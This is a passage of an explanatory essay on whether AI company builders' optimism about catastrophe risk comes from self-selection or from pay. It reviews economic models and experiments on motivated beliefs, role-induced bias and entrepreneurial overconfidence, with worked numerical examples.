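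People who know about the effect can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should work out what the project is probably worth if she is the most optimistic person in the group. In their example, the true value and the errors both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each person in a group of two, and to 1 in a group of four. The last column of the table shows a cruder correction, in which each person learns the group's average estimate and moves halfway towards it in log-odds. This would reduce the share of people who fall below the 5% threshold for joining from 23% to 7%.

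Such corrections are harder to make in real life because people rarely know others' honest estimates. They may also have different priors, in which case a founder can understand the argument perfectly and still conclude that everyone else is wrong, and sometimes she will be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group.

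The example also doesn't fit some real founders. Amodei's estimate of the danger is well above the 5% threshold, so by the example's rule he would have stayed out. If people like him join because they hope to reduce the danger, selection will favour those who are unusually optimistic about what their company can do for safety, and their estimates of the overall risk could be as high as anyone's.

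The calculation applies better to optimism about capabilities. Someone who expects powerful AI in five years has more reason to start a company now than someone who expects it in 30, so founders will mostly be people who expect the fastest progress. But if most experts underestimate progress, as they have in recent years, these people's forecasts will be closest to the truth.

### Selection continues after people join

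Selection continues after entry. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations take their character from the people in them through a cycle of attraction, selection (here meaning hiring) and attrition. People apply to organisations that suit them, the organisations hire those who seem to fit, and those who fit badly leave. Founders can influence an organisation for a long time because they attract and choose the people who will later choose others.

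Billsberry's *ASA Theory* describes the attraction step as the claim that organisations attract people who share their values. People with the same values can still make different forecasts. Two engineers may both care about preventing disasters while one thinks AI is dangerous and the other does not. The cycle will make a company's staff agree about risk only if people's opinions about risk affect whether they apply, get hired or stay.

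Departures matter most after bad news. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposed that some cults seem to become more fanatical after a prophecy fails because their moderate members leave. The average remaining member is then more extreme, even if no individual has changed. The usual explanation is instead that members who have given up a great deal for the belief cannot bear to admit they were wrong. Yudkowsky compared the doubters to the fastest atoms in a trap, which carry away an unusually large share of the energy when they escape and leave the other atoms colder.

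Suppose alarming news doubles the odds of catastrophe that each employee in the joining example gives, which adds 0.69 to each estimate in log-odds. If all the employees stayed, their average estimate would rise from 2.9% to 5.6%. But if everyone who now puts the risk above 5% resigns, the company loses two thirds of its staff, and the remaining employees' average is 3.3%. Outside observers might conclude that the company had ignored the news, even though every employee had taken it equally seriously.

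Real companies are unlikely to lose two thirds of their staff like this, and some of the most worried people may stay to make the technology safer. Yudkowsky's evidence is also anecdotal. He cites a cult member who left as soon as the promised flying saucer failed to land, the split among the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, and a mailing list that moved to the left after most of its libertarians gave up on it. A reader of the essay later quoted a 2011 article by the journalist Vaughan Bell, which reports that follow-up studies of failed prophecies did not find the expected surge in recruitment, and that most of the groups had made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. So cults may not need a special explanation, although any group that loses its doubters still becomes more convinced on average.

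Yudkowsky also suggests that undecided members may become more extreme once they hear arguments from only one side. Any such change of mind is an effect of the job, though not of pay, because it comes from the influence of colleagues. Selection contributes only by changing who those colleagues are.

### Learning only from projects that went ahead

Potential founders may also be too hopeful because projects nobody carried out leave no record for them to learn from. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who do not know how well their first impression of a project predicts its profits. They look up recorded projects that give them the same impression, and invest if those projects earned more than they cost on average.

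This version of Jehiel's example uses invented numbers. Half of all business ideas are lucrative and bring in 100, while the other half are poor and bring in nothing. Starting any of them costs 60. A lucrative idea looks good to half of the people who examine it and medium to the rest, while a poor idea looks bad to half and medium to the rest. A medium-looking idea is equally likely to be lucrative or poor, so it is worth 50 on average, and nobody should pay 60 to start it.

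Now suppose that experienced investors have started only the ideas that looked good to them, so every existing business is lucrative. A newcomer studies these businesses, and half of them look medium to him. He concludes that medium-looking ideas bring in 100, so he invests in one. If all investors learn this way, they start some poor businesses too, and the record becomes a little more realistic. Two thirds of the existing businesses that look medium to a newcomer are then lucrative, so he expects a medium-looking idea to bring in about 67. That is still more than the cost, so he invests and loses 10 on average.

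Experienced investors make newcomers more overoptimistic because their good judgement keeps failures out of the record. The bias would disappear if everyone had the same impression of each project. Any project in the record that looked medium to a newcomer would then have looked medium to its founder too, so the record would show how such projects really perform.

Unlike the overoptimism in Van den Steen's model, this error can affect people who never join. Anyone who judges the prospects of AI start-ups by looking only at existing ones may overrate them, so builders and outsiders could give similar answers in a survey and both be too hopeful. The error could also contribute to too many firms entering a market. However, Jehiel's model is about commercial returns and has little bearing on catastrophe, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

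### What selection predicts

If selection alone explains builders' optimism, people who join AI companies should be more optimistic before they join than similar people who do not. Employees should not become more optimistic because their stakes have grown. Researchers need to follow individuals to test this, because a company's average optimism can rise just because less optimistic employees leave.

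Comparing employees who own many shares with employees who own few would not be a fair test of whether owning shares makes people optimistic. The most optimistic people may have joined earliest, when companies had to offer more equity, or may have accepted a lower salary in exchange for more shares. Employees with more shares would then be more optimistic even if the shares had no influence on anyone's beliefs.

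Beliefs that stay the same after someone joins a company are not necessarily well founded either. Krusper (2022) ran an experiment in which some participants chose some of their investments and others were assigned theirs. All of them then watched prices change over several rounds, which gave them information about the quality of the investments. The participants who had chosen responded less to the price changes, whether the news was good or bad. This was true even of investments they did not own, so a financial stake cannot be the whole explanation. An employee who was too optimistic when she joined might therefore remain so for years, even if her equity had no influence on her beliefs.

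Changes in a company's value are also an imperfect test. If a company's shares double in price after it releases an impressive new system, its employees have a larger stake, but they have also learned something about what AI can do. If they become more optimistic about capabilities, either explanation could account for it. If they also become less worried about catastrophe, that would be better evidence that pay influences their views, since a commercial success gives them little reason to think that more powerful systems will be safe.

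## Can pay change what a person believes?

Economists have proposed two main theories of how pay could change what someone sincerely believes. Researchers have also tested the idea by randomly assigning people a financial stake or a side to defend. In most of these experiments, people's beliefs moved towards what served their interests, though usually by much less than the difference self-selection could produce. Most of the experiments also gave participants something to argue for, which makes the effect of money hard to isolate.

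### Workers who decide that a dangerous job is safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens published the earlier theory in 1982, in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with what they have chosen to do. FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarises the paper's example, in which high wages attract workers to a hazardous industry. The workers then persuade themselves that the job is safe, so they don't buy safety equipment.

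The theory assumes that beliefs affect how people feel. Someone who thinks her job could kill her is worse off even if she never has an accident. It also assumes that people have some control over what they believe, and that a belief, once adopted, guides their later decisions. People therefore weigh the comfort of a belief against the mistakes it will lead them to make.

Suppose a worker spends a year in a dangerous job before a safety guard goes on sale. The guard costs $1,500 and removes all risk for the following year. Without it, she has a 2% chance that year of an accident that would cost her $100,000, an expected loss of $2,000, so the guard is worth buying. But fear is also costly. Each percentage point of risk that she believes in makes a year as unpleasant as losing $1,000 would. Her costs depend on what she believes:

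| Believed risk | Fear in the first year | Buys the guard? | Guard or expected accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | $2,000 | Yes | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 0.75% | $750 | Yes | $1,500 | $2,250 |
| 0% | $0 | No | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The middle row shows the lowest estimate of the danger at which she would still buy the guard, because a second year without it would seem to cost her $750 in accidents and $750 in fear. Believing that the job is safe costs her even less, so she chooses that belief and works without the guard. If the law required the guard, she could keep her comforting belief and pay only $1,500. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety legislation can leave workers better off even when they could have bought the equipment themselves.

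Real workers do not seem to ignore danger completely. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite earlier research in which workers in riskier industries also perceived more risk. However, workers could rank industries correctly and still underestimate the danger in all of them.

In this theory, pay influences beliefs indirectly. High wages draw people into the job, and fear then gives them a motive to believe it is safe. How far they deceive themselves depends on how much a mistake would hurt them. An ordinary engineer at an AI company has very little influence on whether AI causes a catastrophe, so a falsely comforting belief does her almost no harm. A chief executive's mistakes matter more. The theory therefore predicts more complacency about safety among junior staff than among the people who run the companies.

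### Treating a payoff as evidence

The economist Guy Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, proposed a theory in which people do not choose their beliefs at all. Wanting something to be true simply makes it seem more likely. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that a person would give to an outcome *s* if she had nothing to gain or lose, then the probability she actually gives it is

π(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × exp(ψ × *f*(*s*)),

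where *f*(*s*) is her payoff in that outcome and the symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The number ψ describes the person. It is positive for optimists, negative for pessimists and zero for people whose interests do not affect their beliefs. The formula has the same form as the standard rule for learning from evidence, so an optimist reasons as though her own gain were a clue that the outcome will happen.

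Mayraz derives this formula from four assumptions. Interests cannot make a certain event doubtful or an impossible one possible. Changing the payoff in one outcome does not affect the relative probability the person assigns to two others. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change beliefs, because it gives the person no more reason to prefer one outcome over another. Finally, a small change in payoffs produces only a small change in beliefs.

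With only two outcomes the formula becomes simpler, as Mayraz (2008), in an earlier version of *Priors and Desires*, shows. The log-odds of catastrophe fall by ψ times the difference between the person's payoffs without a catastrophe and with one. In the joining example, the evidence supported a 10% risk and selection alone produced a company whose average employee put it at 2.9%. Pay produces the same figure if everyone joins at 10% and their stake then lowers their log-odds by 1.33:

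| Size of the stake | Log-odds of catastrophe | Believed risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.20 | 10% |
| Half | −2.86 | 5.4% |
| Full | −3.53 | 2.9% |
| Double | −4.86 | 0.8% |

Employees' beliefs should therefore change after they acquire a stake, change more if the stake is larger, and change back if they sell. The theory also predicts that beliefs will respond to events with no bearing on the question. If a fall in interest rates makes an AI company's shares more valuable, its staff should become less worried about catastrophe, although they have learned nothing about AI. Such a fall would be a better test than a rise in the share price after a successful product.

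Mayraz applies the theory to a 1968 study in which people betting on horses became more confident in their horse after placing the bet. He also shows that an optimist who owns a risky investment will underestimate its risk and want to buy more. By the same reasoning, an employee might keep shares that she would otherwise have sold, and her larger stake would then strengthen the belief that made her keep them.

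The payoffs in the formula measure how much an outcome matters to a person, so having shares worth a thousand times as much does not make someone's stake a thousand times as large. Suppose the value of wealth to a person grows with its logarithm, and an employee and a founder each have $1 million outside the company. If the employee's shares will be worth $2 million without a catastrophe and nothing with one, her stake is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A founder with $2 billion in shares has a stake of ln 2,001 ≈ 7.60, about seven times as large. If the employee's log-odds of catastrophe fall by 1.33, the founder's fall by 9.2, and the formula predicts that he will put the risk at about 1 in 90,000.

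Amodei's public estimate of 10 to 25% is very different from the result in the example. He may have an unusually low ψ, or he may not believe the figure he gives. But if his estimate is sincere, his shares cannot have affected him nearly as much as the example assumes.

### Does money alone change a forecast?

Mayraz tested his theory in *Wishful Thinking* (2011) on 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied economics, business or finance. He showed them charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and asked them to predict the price at a later date. In half the sessions the students played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half they played bakers, who earned more if it was low. The price could be anything from £4,000 to £16,000, and in most sessions every £1,000 of imaginary profit was worth £1 in real money. All the students could also earn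 a bonus for accuracy.

Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than bakers did, with a standard error of £123. The gap was less than 4% of the possible range, and about 0.27 standard deviations of the students' forecasts. The students had no opponent to persuade and no reason to take pride in a particular price, so the gap seems to come from the money.

Some students may have deliberately misreported their predictions, but this would probably make the gap smaller. A cautious farmer has a reason to predict a slightly low price, because she would then earn the accuracy bonus when her harvest sold badly. Thirteen students admitted to misreporting, and Mayraz left them out of the main analysis. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

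The gap between the farmers' and bakers' predictions was £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the others, although chance could explain this difference. If the bias came from students who thought the task was hopeless and wrote down whatever price they wanted, the gap should have been largest among the least confident.

The theory also predicts more bias where people are less certain. If someone's beliefs about the price follow a bell curve with variance σ² and her payoff rises steadily with the price, her average forecast moves by ψ × stake × σ². On the six charts that students found hardest to predict, the gap was £635, compared with £269 on the other six.

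The experiment gives much weaker evidence that larger stakes produce more bias, which is the prediction that matters most for pay. In two sessions, Mayraz halved the amount students earned from the wheat price. The gap was £260 in these sessions and £495 in the others. This is close to what the theory predicts, but only 24 of the students in the analysis had the smaller stake, and the data are also consistent with the stake's size having no effect.

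### Taking a side

Other experiments gave people a side in a dispute as well as a stake in it. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In each pair, one student played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other the defendant. Each pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and the result counted towards their course grades. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff received the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages.

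Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for a close guess. The researchers asked some pairs to consider the weaknesses of their own case. In the 26 pairs who were not asked to do this, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a large gap given that the actual award was $30,560. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. Across the whole experiment, the two guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs who settled and $41,800 in pairs who never did.

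The bias seems to form largely while people read the evidence. In a 1995 experiment with a similar dispute, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case and others afterwards. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) calculate in *Self-Persuasion* that learning their side first widened participants' disagreement about the judge's award by 0.93 standard deviations. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2019, the effect was smaller but still substantial, at 0.39 standard deviations.

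Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. But people can evaluate information selectively without wishing for a particular outcome. Mayraz (2013), in a later version of *Wishful Thinking*, points out that the participants expected to argue their case, so they may have concentrated on the arguments they would need and then failed to correct for that focus. In that case, their task would have caused the bias, and the money might have had little effect.

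People can become biased even without a financial stake. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students acted out an insider trading case before the US Supreme Court. Students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the accused trader or play a judge. In most terms they spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The judges' predictions fell in between.

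Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for this effect. He notes that in earlier research the bias persisted after people gave up their roles, when they no longer had any motive to favour one side. They may have built a coherent account of the case and kept believing it.

Schwardmann and colleagues found a similar effect among experienced debaters who cared about winning. They surveyed 473 people at four international tournaments, where the organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement. After 15 minutes of preparation, just before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true and the chance that their side would do well in the other rooms where the same motion was being debated. The second estimate measured their confidence in the case itself,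 since their own skill could not affect those debates.

On the factual questions, the two sides' answers differed by an average of 7.2 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations), with each side's answers favoring its own position. Their answers about the likely winner differed by 5.9 points (0.23 standard deviations). The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between two charities, one of which had a position on the motion. Before the debate, the side they had to argue made no clear difference to these donations, so 15 minutes of preparation seems to have changed their view of the facts more than their values.

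Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly narrow the gaps. At the two online tournaments, most of the gap on factual questions remained on the second day, even though the participants had debated other motions in between. More experienced debaters were about half as biased as beginners on the facts, but their confidence in their assigned side was just as biased.

The bias may also have been useful, because debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. Similarly, founders who believe their own pitch might be better at persuading investors and recruits. They would then have a reason to be optimistic about capabilities even if they owned few shares.

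### Experts working for one side

The experiment most like ordinary professional employment involved forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 of them to review the same case files. The researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts used two standard tests to score how dangerous the offenders were.

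Forensic experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, reports differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The experts believed they were giving professional opinions in a real case, so they had good reason to take care. However, both groups were paid, and the researchers varied only who seemed to be paying. The result shows that working for one side can change an expert's judgement, but it doesn't show whether a higher fee would change it more.

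Selection also affects forensic psychologists. Neal asked 206 of them whose cases they would accept when a defendant might face execution. Eighteen would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.04, compared with 3.33 for those who would work for any party. So some of the difference between the two sides' experts may exist before anyone hires them, even in a profession where an experiment has shown that the job changes people's judgement.

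The experts did not recognise the bias in themselves. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers later sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to the bias. Public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. This supports the doubts about the Anthropic employee's feeling that his shares hardly influenced him.

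Not every experiment of this kind finds a bias in people's conclusions. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of a witness in a child abuse case. They randomly assigned participants to work for the defence, the lawyer supporting the prosecution or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, although those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the witness's statement.

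The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so it could have missed a small one. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two other teams that tried to influence mock experts with letters from opposing sides. Only one team produced a bias.

The bias seems strongest where the evidence leaves room for judgement. Otzipka and Volbert note that in the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, the difference was clearer on a test for psychopathy than on a more standardised test of reoffending risk. They also cite research on child abuse cases in which experts' opinions favoured the side that hired them mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Mayraz's students were also more biased on the charts they found harder to read.

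This pattern suggests that any influence of pay on builders' beliefs about AI should be much stronger on questions they can't yet test. An engineer can check whether a new system passes a programming test, so her shares are unlikely to change what she thinks of the result. Nobody can yet run a comparable check on whether humanity could control a far more capable system, so the effect of pay should be easiest to find on questions like that.

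### Do rewards for accuracy remove the bias?

Mayraz varied the maximum accuracy bonus between sessions and found no sign that larger bonuses reduced bias. The gap between farmers and bakers was £298 with a bonus of up to £1, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase may be due to chance, but the results count against theories in which people choose comforting beliefs and accept losing money for them. In the version he tested, a bonus five times as large should have cut the bias to a fifth.

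Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 on randomly chosen questions. The gap on factual questions hardly changed, from 7.5 to 8.1 points. The gap on the likely winner fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from an increase of about 1 point to a decrease of about 9. The larger prize might therefore have had no effect or removed the bias entirely.

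Even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to be accurate. Neutral adjudicators who answered the same questions had a 69% chance of winning it, compared with 65% for the debaters, so the bias cost a debater about €2 on average. An incentive this weak unsurprisingly made little difference, and the result doesn't show that people would remain biased if accuracy were worth thousands of euros.

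Large rewards might also encourage people to collect better information. In Mayraz's theory, this reduces bias by reducing uncertainty, but only if good information exists. Investors can often find out more about a company's sales, but it is much harder to get evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe decades from now. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction.

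### From small bets to company shares

To compare these results with the joining example, suppose that a stake in an AI company shifts people's estimates of catastrophe by as many standard deviations as the experiments shifted participants' answers. One standard deviation in the joining example is 1 in log-odds. Most of the experiments measured the gap between two groups with opposite interests, so the shift from a neutral position is roughly half the gap. The table applies that shift to an estimate of 10%. The lawsuit result in the table comes from an earlier experiment in the series by Loewenstein, Babcock and their colleagues.

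| Experiment | Participants | Gap between sides, in standard deviations | 10% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat prices | 132 students | 0.27 | 8.9% |
| Debates: factual questions | 473 debaters | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Debates: likely winner | 473 debaters | 0.23 | 9.0% |
| Lawsuit: judge's award | 160 participants | 0.83 | 6.8% |
| Forensic risk scores | 108 experts | up to 0.85 | 6.8% |

Taking someone from 10% to 2.9% would require a shift of 1.33 standard deviations from a neutral position, about three times the largest shift in the table and ten times the one that money produced in the wheat experiment. The larger results may also be exaggerated. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the average effect in their tournaments was about 21% of the average in the laboratory studies they reviewed. They suggest this may be because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers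 choose topics that leave plenty of room for bias.

Pay at an AI company could still have a much greater effect, because a student in the wheat experiment could gain at most £12 from the price, while an employee's shares may be worth millions. But the result can't simply be scaled up. If the bias grew in proportion to the money, a stake of £1 million would move a forecast by more than 10,000 standard deviations. The effect must level off at some point, and experiments with stakes of a few pounds cannot show where.

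The experiments were also short. Most participants had a stake or a side for no more than a few hours, whereas employees usually wait years for their shares to vest. More time might strengthen the bias, because an employee can spend years reading selectively and explaining her company's plans to others. It might also weaken the bias, because she will see some of her forecasts fail.

The little evidence on timing is inconclusive. In one term, Spamann's students received their roles five days before the exercise, and the difference between the two sides was, if anything, smaller than when students had half an hour. But he also gave them different reading that term. He cites another study in which law students were still biased at the end of a competition that took most of them more than 30 hours over several weeks.

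The wheat experiment is most relevant to optimism about capabilities, because a farmer earns more if the price rises and an employee with shares earns more if AI sells well. Beliefs about catastrophe are different because a catastrophe would harm builders and people who own no shares equally. In Mayraz's theory, anyone who wants to survive already has a large stake in AI being safe. Outsiders should therefore be too hopeful as well, and builders should be more hopeful than outsiders only to the extent that their shares add to that stake.

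Pay could add only a little to the bias that people already have from wanting to live. Suppose that the evidence supports a 30% risk of human extinction, and that outsiders say 15% because they would prefer to survive. That preference has lowered their log-odds by 0.89. If a builder's shares matter to her a tenth as much as her survival does, they lower her log-odds by a further 0.09, and she says 14%. Pay may have more influence than this calculation allows, since people think about it more often than about human extinction. But anyone who uses pay to explain a large gap between builders and outsiders has to explain why wanting money would distort beliefs so much more than wanting to stay alive.

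Wanting to keep her job may give a builder a stronger motive to think AI is safe than owning shares that will be valuable if there is no catastrophe. If she put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, she might feel obliged to resign, and would lose her salary and unvested shares whether or not the catastrophe happened. Believing the risk is 3% lets her stay with a clear conscience. She is then more like Akerlof and Dickens's workers than Mayraz's farmers, who lost nothing by expecting a low price. The forensic experts faced a milder version of this pressure, since a lawyer who dislikes an expert's opinion can hire someone else next time. But nobody in these experiments had to choose between an honest belief and a career.

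## Are entrepreneurs optimists before they start, or do they become so?

Entrepreneurs risk their savings and careers on their beliefs, which none of the participants in those experiments had to do. They are also the closest well-studied group to AI founders, whose optimism most needs explaining. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. About half had invested at least $20,000, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more.

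On average, the owners rated their own chances of success at 8.1 in 10, and a third rated them at 10 in 10. They rated the chances of "any business like yours" at only 5.9 in 10. Some 68% rated their own chances above those of similar firms, and 5% rated them below. Badly prepared owners were about as confident as well-prepared ones. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in how owners rated their own chances.

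The owners were almost certainly too hopeful, but by less than it first appears. Cooper and colleagues cite a government study in which 46% of new or newly transferred businesses closed or changed hands within 18 months, and 71% within four and a half years. A newcomer had a 29% chance of lasting four and a half years, but an owner who had already survived 18 months had a 54% chance (29/54). Established owners therefore had some reason to rate their chances above the average beginner's, though 54% is still well below 81%. The comparison is rough because the survey did not define success and the government study counted even the sale of a thriving shop as a change of hands.

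The survey can't show where the confidence came from, because the typical respondent had already owned the business for 12 months. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call bolstering and usually explain by cognitive dissonance. But selection could produce the same answers without any bolstering, because someone who gave her idea a 3 in 10 chance of success would probably never have started the business, and so would not have received the questionnaire.

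Owners who had only just started were as optimistic as those who had been in business for 16 months or more, which is weak evidence that their confidence did not build up gradually while they ran the business. But it could have jumped when they decided to start, and some doubters may have quit before the survey reached them.

### Forgetting who else has entered

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) studied the decision to enter a market in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose whether to enter a market in which only a few top-ranked entrants shared a prize and the rest lost money. Rank depended on chance in some rounds and on skill in others.

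A version with invented payoffs shows how the game works. Suppose that the top four entrants share $40 and every other entrant loses $10. If *E* people enter, and *E* is at least four, their combined profit is

40 − 10 × (*E* − 4).

The entrants' combined profit is zero when eight people enter, and with 11, they lose $30 in total. Someone who thinks she is no better than the other entrants should therefore stay out if she expects more than eight entrants, including herself.

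More people entered when skill decided the ranking than when chance did. The prizes were the same in both kinds of round, so neither the money nor a taste for gambling explains the difference. People seem to have entered because they expected to outperform the others.

Camerer and Lovallo also varied how they recruited participants. They told some recruits, but not others, beforehand that the game would reward skill, which gave people who thought they would be good at it a reason to volunteer. The excess of entrants was larger in the groups that knew, even though their members had more reason to be cautious, since everyone else had volunteered on the same basis. Camerer and Lovallo call this failure to consider who else had volunteered "reference group neglect."

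The mistake can be large. If only the top 30% of the general population volunteers, a volunteer who is better than 80% of that population is better than just a third of her rivals. An AI founder who is a far better engineer than most could likewise overestimate how she compares with other AI founders. People also overrate what they choose in Van den Steen's model, but there the cause is honest disagreement about which option is best, whereas here people overlook how strong the other volunteers are, which they could have worked out.

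Grieco and Hogarth dispute that overconfidence is responsible. They argue that people like taking uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even if they don't overestimate their ability. Their experiment supported this explanation, although it also found reference group neglect. The difficulty of the task matters too. In later entry games, too many people entered contests with easy tasks, at the expense of contests with hard ones. Moore and Healy's theory would predict this, since people tend to rank themselves too low on hard tasks. Starting a leading AI company is hard, so the theory gives no reason to expect many overconfident founders.

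The volunteers in the skill game had no firm or shares when they decided to enter, so self-selection can bring together people who overrate their chances before the job can affect them. But the experiment ended too soon to show how running a business affects people's beliefs.

### Questioning people before they start

Dawson and colleagues could follow people for much longer using the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991 with about 12,000 people in 5,000 households. Every year, interviewers asked them whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time, worse off or about the same, and whether they were better off than a year earlier. Each answer to the second question can be used to check the previous year's answer to the first.

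Suppose an employee expects to be better off next year, and a year later reports that nothing has changed. If "better" counts as 1, "same" as 0 and "worse" as −1, her forecast error is 1 − 0 = +1. A positive average over many people and years means they were too optimistic.

Because the survey ran for 18 rounds, Dawson and colleagues could look up what people had forecast while they were still employees, years before some of them began to work for themselves. They compared these future entrepreneurs with employees who never became self-employed during the survey, and with people who were already established in self-employment:

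| Group | Average forecast | Average outcome | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who never became self-employed | 0.239 | 0.102 | 0.138 |
| Employees who later became self-employed | 0.315 | 0.099 | 0.216 |
| Established self-employed | 0.347 | 0.092 | 0.254 |

All three groups were too optimistic. Their outcomes were almost identical, but their expectations differed. Future entrepreneurs were already more optimistic than their colleagues before they had a business, and the self-employed were more optimistic still.

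The second row may have an innocent explanation, which is that people become self-employed because their jobs have disappointed them. Dawson and colleagues illustrate this with two types of worker who cannot tell at first which type they are. One type earns 100 as an employee and the other earns 50, while both would earn 60 if self-employed. Everyone sensibly expects to earn the average, 75, as an employee. After a year, the workers who received 50 leave to become self-employed. A researcher looking back would find that the future self-employed had overestimated their pay by 25 and the others had underestimated theirs by 25, although nobody had been irrational.

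In that case, however, future entrepreneurs would have had worse outcomes than other employees but not higher forecasts. Dawson and colleagues found that their forecasts were significantly higher. They also looked at employees who said they would like to start a business in the next 12 months. These employees made their forecasts in the same interview, so later disappointments could not have affected who was in the group. Their average forecast error was 0.246, compared with 0.129 for employees who did not want to start a business.

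### How much of the gap comes first?

The errors in the table are higher for the self-employed than for employees who never left, by 0.254 − 0.138 = 0.116, and higher for future entrepreneurs than for those same employees, by 0.216 − 0.138 = 0.078. By the simplest calculation, about two thirds of the gap existed before entry.

Dawson and colleagues prefer another method. They first predict each person's outcome from past outcomes, employment status and other information. They then estimate how much more likely each group is to make a hopeful forecast than employees who never left, comparing people with the same predicted outcome, age, sex, education and marital status. The coefficient is 0.098 for future entrepreneurs and 0.293 for the established self-employed, on a scale where the unexplained variation in people's forecasts has a standard deviation of 1. By this method, only about a third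 of the gap in optimism between the established self-employed and employees was there before people became self-employed.

| Method | Full gap | Gap before entry | Share before entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, adjusted for predicted outcomes | 0.293 | 0.098 | 33% |
| Forecast errors, unadjusted | 0.116 | 0.078 | 67% |
| Forecast errors, adjusted for personal characteristics | 0.135 | 0.086 | 64% |

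The methods give different results partly because of age. Optimism declines as people get older, and the self-employed were 44 on average, compared with 35 for the future entrepreneurs. A 44-year-old who is as hopeful as a 35-year-old is unusually hopeful for her age, so adjusting for age makes the self-employed look more optimistic and the future entrepreneurs less so. The methods also differ in how they handle disappointing outcomes. After adjustment for personal characteristics, future entrepreneurs did slightly worse as employees than people who stayed employees, and measuring optimism by forecast error counts this as optimism even if it was bad luck.

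The preferred method is therefore more credible, but its estimate is imprecise. The reported significance of the 0.098 estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.16. Even if the full gap of 0.293 were exactly right, the share that came before entry could be anywhere from about an eighth to just over a half. The central estimates of that share range from about a third to two thirds, and the data do not support anything more exact.

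The rise after entry is the less secure of the two findings. It is significant at the 1% level in the preferred method. But when Dawson and colleagues compared the outcomes of people who had made the same forecast, future entrepreneurs did significantly worse than employees who never left, while the established self-employed did not. On that test, self-employment did not increase optimism. Dawson and colleagues consider the test less reliable, because it can miss differences in optimism when people's forecasts are poor predictors of what will happen to them.

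Another problem is that the groups do not contain the same people. The future entrepreneurs were 780 employees. The 809 established self-employed had worked for themselves for at least a year and would continue for at least another. Some may have been self-employed since before the survey began, and the group excludes those who gave up quickly. If the most hopeful owners persist the longest, part of the apparent rise in optimism comes from selection after entry, the process that Yudkowsky described in cults.

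### Self-employment is more than a stake

Even if self-employment increases optimism, money may not be the reason. Dawson and colleagues suggest that running a business encourages wishful thinking, because the future is uncertain and owners feel in control of it. Planning can add to this, because people who plan a complicated project tend to treat the best case as the likely one. Dawson and colleagues cite research in which start-ups with formal plans made the least realistic forecasts. An owner also has a large stake in the business's success because she keeps the profit. She acquires the stake, the sense of control and the plans at about the same time, so annual interviews cannot separate their effects.

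The data on former owners don't settle the matter either. Employees who had once been self-employed had a coefficient of 0.122, much closer to the 0.098 of future entrepreneurs than to the 0.293 of established owners. Optimism seems to fade when people return to a job. This fits Mayraz's theory, which predicts that beliefs will change back when a stake disappears, but a former owner has also given up her plans and her independence, and those losses could explain the change too.

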